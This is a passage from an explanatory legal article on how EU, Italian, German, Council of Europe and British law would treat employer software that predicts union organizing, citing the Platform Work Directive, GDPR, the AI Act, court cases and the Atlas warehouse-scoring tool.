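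The delay matters because a worker generally can't sue a private company under a directive until her government has put it into law. She may be able to claim damages from the state, but that is a slow way to stop a company from scoring her. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can fine governments that are late. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million last year for its delay on a directive protecting whistleblowers.

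The Czech Republic, one of the late states, published a draft in the summer, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected its main provisions to take effect on January 1, 2027. In Germany, the upper house of parliament was still asking the government for a draft this autumn, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*. In May, the German government had said it did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

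### Union data under the GDPR

Employees outside platform work rely mainly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveals trade union membership unless an exception applies. Employers may, for example, process membership records where employment law requires it. They may also use information that a person has plainly made public, which would not include posts in a closed group. Explicit consent is another exception, but a worker who fears for her job can rarely refuse freely. No exception seems to allow an employer to use membership records to forecast a union drive.

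Article 9 refers to union membership, not sympathy, but the Court of Justice has read its protected categories broadly. In 2022 the Court held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, because readers could deduce it. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it said that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it held that online pharmacy orders are health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. A program's guess that Dana, the likely organizer in the earlier example, already belongs to a union could therefore count as protected data. The Court has not said how probable an inference must be.

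A forecast that Dana will join a union next year is harder to fit into Article 9, because she has no membership to reveal. Her lawyer could argue that support for unions is a political opinion, which the article also protects. But the Platform Work Directive bans inferring membership and predicting the exercise of rights in separate clauses, which suggests that its drafters did not think a ban on inferring membership would also cover predictions. The Court does not appear to have decided whether Article 9 covers such forecasts.

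Dana would still have some protection if Article 9 did not apply. An employer needs a lawful ground for processing any personal data, and it would probably claim a "legitimate interest", which a regulator or court must weigh against the worker's rights. The wish to keep a union out would carry little weight against freedom of association, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The employer must also tell workers why it collects their data, and it generally can't reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. An employer that surveyed workers to improve the restrooms would struggle to justify using their answers to estimate how likely they are to unionize. Dana can ask to see her data, including any profile of her, and the employer must normally reply within a month.

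A rating for a 400-person warehouse is probably not personal data, because it does not describe any individual worker. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to that person by its content, purpose or effect. A score for six people on a loading dock might meet that test, especially if managers used it to decide whom to move. The GDPR also applies before the score exists, because software such as Atlas processes personal data when it reads individual workers' comments to produce a building's score.

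The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems, as Simet and Bacciarelli note. Having a manager approve the program's choice may not avoid the restriction. In a 2023 case about credit ratings, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the person who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A manager who transfers whomever the program flags would come close to meeting that test.

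### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned outright the use of AI systems that sort people by their biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer whether they belong to a union. Few employers are likely to try this, because attendance records and survey answers are easier to get and probably more informative.

A second ban, in force since the same day, may affect more employers. It prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to systems that use biometric data, so it covers software that detects anger in a worker's voice but not in her messages. Atlas analyzes written comments, so the ban would not apply to it.

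The Act treats some other employment software as "high-risk", including systems that help employers hire, promote or dismiss people, or that monitor and evaluate their behavior. Employers will have to assign people to oversee these systems and tell workers and their representatives before using them. A system that scores Dana would probably qualify, but one that scores her building might not. These duties would regulate union prediction without forbidding it. The Act does ban predicting that a person will commit a crime when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits.

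The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments supported postponing the duties for employment systems to December 2, 2027. That appears to be the current date.

### Proposals to cover every worker

Lawyers and politicians have noticed that ordinary employees have weaker protection than couriers. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), labor law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano pointed out that an employer can obey data-protection rules while setting unreasonable targets. They want the EU to ban monitoring union activity in every workplace.

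The most specific proposal is the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution that asks the Commission for a law covering every worker and employer in the EU. The law would prohibit processing "data for the prediction of the exercise of fundamental rights", including freedom of association. The equivalent ban in the Platform Work Directive is limited to "personal data". Read literally, the resolution's wording would also cover a tool that predicted organizing from staff turnover and the distance to a union office. The drafters may not have intended the difference, and the Commission could easily add "personal".

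The Parliament can't make the Commission propose a law. The Commission replied by promising a legislative act, subject to consulting unions and employers, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. That consultation, on a planned Quality Jobs Act, closed on September 28, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) listed more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring among its aims, but did not mention predicting whether workers will exercise their rights. In a statement carried by industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation complained that some of the Commission's options were not legislation. Aloisi and De Stefano reported on November 30 that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to adopt the proposal in early December, but the Commission does not appear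 to have published it by December 5.

The EU would also need the legal power to pass a ban. The article of the EU treaties on social policy excludes the right of association, so a law regulating union organizing directly would invite a legal challenge. The Parliament suggested also relying on the EU's power over data protection, as the Platform Work Directive does. A rule about what employers may do with data is less open to challenge than a rule about how they must treat unions.

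### Strikes and algorithms in Italy

Italian unions won the best-known European case about an algorithm and strikes without needing a ban on prediction. The case concerned Deliveroo, whose riders in Italy booked their shifts through the app each Monday. Those with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., while others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m., when the best shifts had often gone. A rider's reliability score fell if he canceled a booked shift less than 24 hours ahead or failed to log in within 15 minutes of its start. A rider who went on strike therefore risked a lower score and worse shifts.

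Three unions sued, and on December 31, 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system discriminated against riders who missed work because they were striking or ill. The software had no record of why a rider was absent, and the court counted this against Deliveroo. The company made allowances for riders who had an accident or whose app failed, so it could have done the same for strikers. It had to pay the unions €50,000, although it said it had already stopped using the system.

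This ruling did not require proof that the company was hostile to unions, which Section 8(a)(3) requires in most cases. The court found that treating all absences alike was indirect discrimination because it put riders who exercised a right at a disadvantage. The same reasoning would help a worker whom a program marked as unreliable after a walkout. But it may not transfer easily to other countries, because the Bologna court treated union activity as an expression of "personal beliefs" under Italian equality law, and in 2022 the Court of Justice said that the EU directive behind that law does not protect trade union beliefs.

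In 2021 Italy's data-protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million because the company had not properly explained its rating system to riders, ensured that the results were accurate, or given riders a way to contest them. A Milan court annulled the fine, but Italy's highest court overturned that decision in 2023. The authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024 after finding that it had tracked riders' locations when they weren't working and had used facial recognition to check their identities without a legal basis.

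Another Foodinho case is more useful to unions that want to know how a system works. In 2023 a court in Palermo held that the company's refusal to give unions information about its automated systems was anti-union conduct, and ordered the company to disclose it. Italian law already required employers to disclose such systems to workers' representatives. An American union would have to win recognition at the workplace before it could demand the same information.

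### Private life at work

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and also covers Britain, protects workers' privacy under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments bind governments, whose courts must protect employees' privacy from private employers.

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Romania whose employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. In July 2007 the company monitored the account for about a week and confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his brother and his fiancée. It fired him for breaking a rule against personal use of its computers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect him. They had not asked whether the company had warned him that it might read the content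 of his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The Court wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

*López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) had the opposite outcome. The manager of a Spanish supermarket found that monthly losses had grown from about €8,000 in February 2009 to nearly €25,000 in June. The company put up visible cameras at the entrances and hidden ones over the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. After ten days of filming, it fired 14 employees for theft. The Court found no violation, by 14 votes to 3, because the company reasonably suspected serious misconduct and had filmed only the tills, for a short time. It warned that a slight suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough to justify secret filming.

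An employer that secretly scores workers for union sympathy would do badly under both judgments. It would have given no notice, and it could not claim the exception for suspected theft, because organizing is a right and not misconduct. An employer that gives detailed notice is a harder case. In the US, Stern Produce's written warnings to drivers helped it win, but the European Court treats notice as one factor among several. The employer would also have to justify the extent of the monitoring and show that less intrusive means would not work. Neither European case involved a union, so one can only infer how the Court would judge a union score.

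### Works councils in Germany

German employees can often block monitoring before it starts. Workers in any establishment with at least five permanent employees may elect a works council, which represents all staff whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

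The Federal Labor Court has interpreted this rule broadly. A device counts if it can monitor employees, whatever the employer's purpose. In 2016 the court applied the rule to a company's Facebook page because customers could post comments there about individual employees' behavior. A system that collected workers' answers and online comments for a union forecast would probably need agreement on the same grounds if the data could be traced to individuals. The court also counts data about a group if the group is small enough for the pressure of being monitored to reach its members, so the rule would cover a score for a small team more readily than one for a whole warehouse.

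A German employer therefore has to negotiate first, much as Mignucci proposes for American employers. That duty can matter even where privacy law applies. Lower Saxony's data-protection authority tried to stop Amazon from collecting minute-by-minute scanner data at its Winsen warehouse, but a court in Hannover let the collection continue in 2023. A works council can seek limits on such data that the GDPR might not require, such as a ban on using it for discipline.

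The system's main weakness is that workers must elect a works council before it can protect them, and fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have one. An employer that wants to know where its staff might organize may be just as interested in where they might elect a council.

### Britain's construction blacklist

In February 2009 Britain's data-protection regulator raided the office of the Consulting Association, an organization in the English Midlands run by Ian Kerr. It kept files much like the detective files of the 1930s, covering 3,213 construction workers, with notes on their union activities and safety complaints. More than 40 construction companies had paid an annual fee, plus about £2 for each name they checked. Many workers had been turned down for jobs for years without knowing why.

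Kerr's only punishment was a £5,000 fine for failing to register under the Data Protection Act. Workers who obtained their files used them to sue the companies, and in 2016 eight of the largest settled with several hundred people for tens of millions of pounds. In 1999 Parliament had given ministers the power to ban blacklists, but they had not used it because they saw no evidence that blacklists still existed, although this showed very little because the lists were secret.

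The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010 prohibit compiling, using, selling or supplying a list of people who are or were union members, or who have taken part in union activities, if the list's purpose is to help employers discriminate against them. A worker who is refused a job because of such a list can go to an employment tribunal. If the worker produces facts that suggest a violation, the employer has to disprove it. The minimum compensation is £5,000.

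The regulations cover only past and present union membership and activity, so they don't cover a list of people who might join a union one day if none of them has yet joined or taken part in union activities. A consultant's dossier of known activists would almost certainly be illegal, but a ranking of new recruits by personality test might not be.

Other British law fills part of the gap. It is automatically unfair to dismiss someone because she "proposed to" join a union or take part in its activities. In *Fitzpatrick v. British Railways Board* (1991), British Rail had fired a woman after learning about her union activism in earlier jobs. The Court of Appeal ruled for her, reasoning that British Rail cared about her past only because it feared she would do the same again. The decision resembles *Parexel* because in both cases the employer acted on a prediction. Employers also may not penalize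 a worker to deter her from joining a union. But Britain has no close equivalent of Section 8(a)(1), so a worker whose employer has scored her but taken no action against her would have to rely on data-protection law, which still largely follows the GDPR.

Before the 2024 election, the now-governing Labour Party promised to outlaw the use of predictive technology for blacklisting. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers extend blacklisting regulations to lists that employers use to discriminate, even if nobody compiled them for that purpose. The government planned to introduce new blacklisting rules in 2027. Their effect on the prediction of union organizing will depend on whether ministers also extend the definition of a blacklist to cover people who have not yet joined a union or taken part in its activities.

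### Atlas and two British warehouses

Atlas's highest risk tier includes two British warehouses, BHX4 near Coventry and EMA4 in Sutton Coldfield. The GMB union lost a recognition vote at BHX4 by 28 votes in July 2024, and the documents recorded an earlier strike at EMA4. According to Novara Media, the GMB called the technology "Orwellian". Its organizer Rachel Fagan said the public deserved to know "if" Amazon was using Atlas or similar systems in Britain. Her caution was reasonable, since the documents date from 2024.

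Michael Newman, a partner at the law firm Leigh Day, was more definite. He said that calling high scores "better" made it clear that Amazon thinks "the union is bad", and that this contradicted its claim that it doesn't want to deter workers from joining one. He is probably right about Amazon's attitude, but British law doesn't forbid employers to dislike unions, and Amazon denies that it uses Atlas to counter them.

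The blacklisting regulations would not cover the ratings, because a rating of a building is not a list of people. The regulations might apply if managers at a British site used a rating to draw up a list of the organizers there and then discriminated against them.
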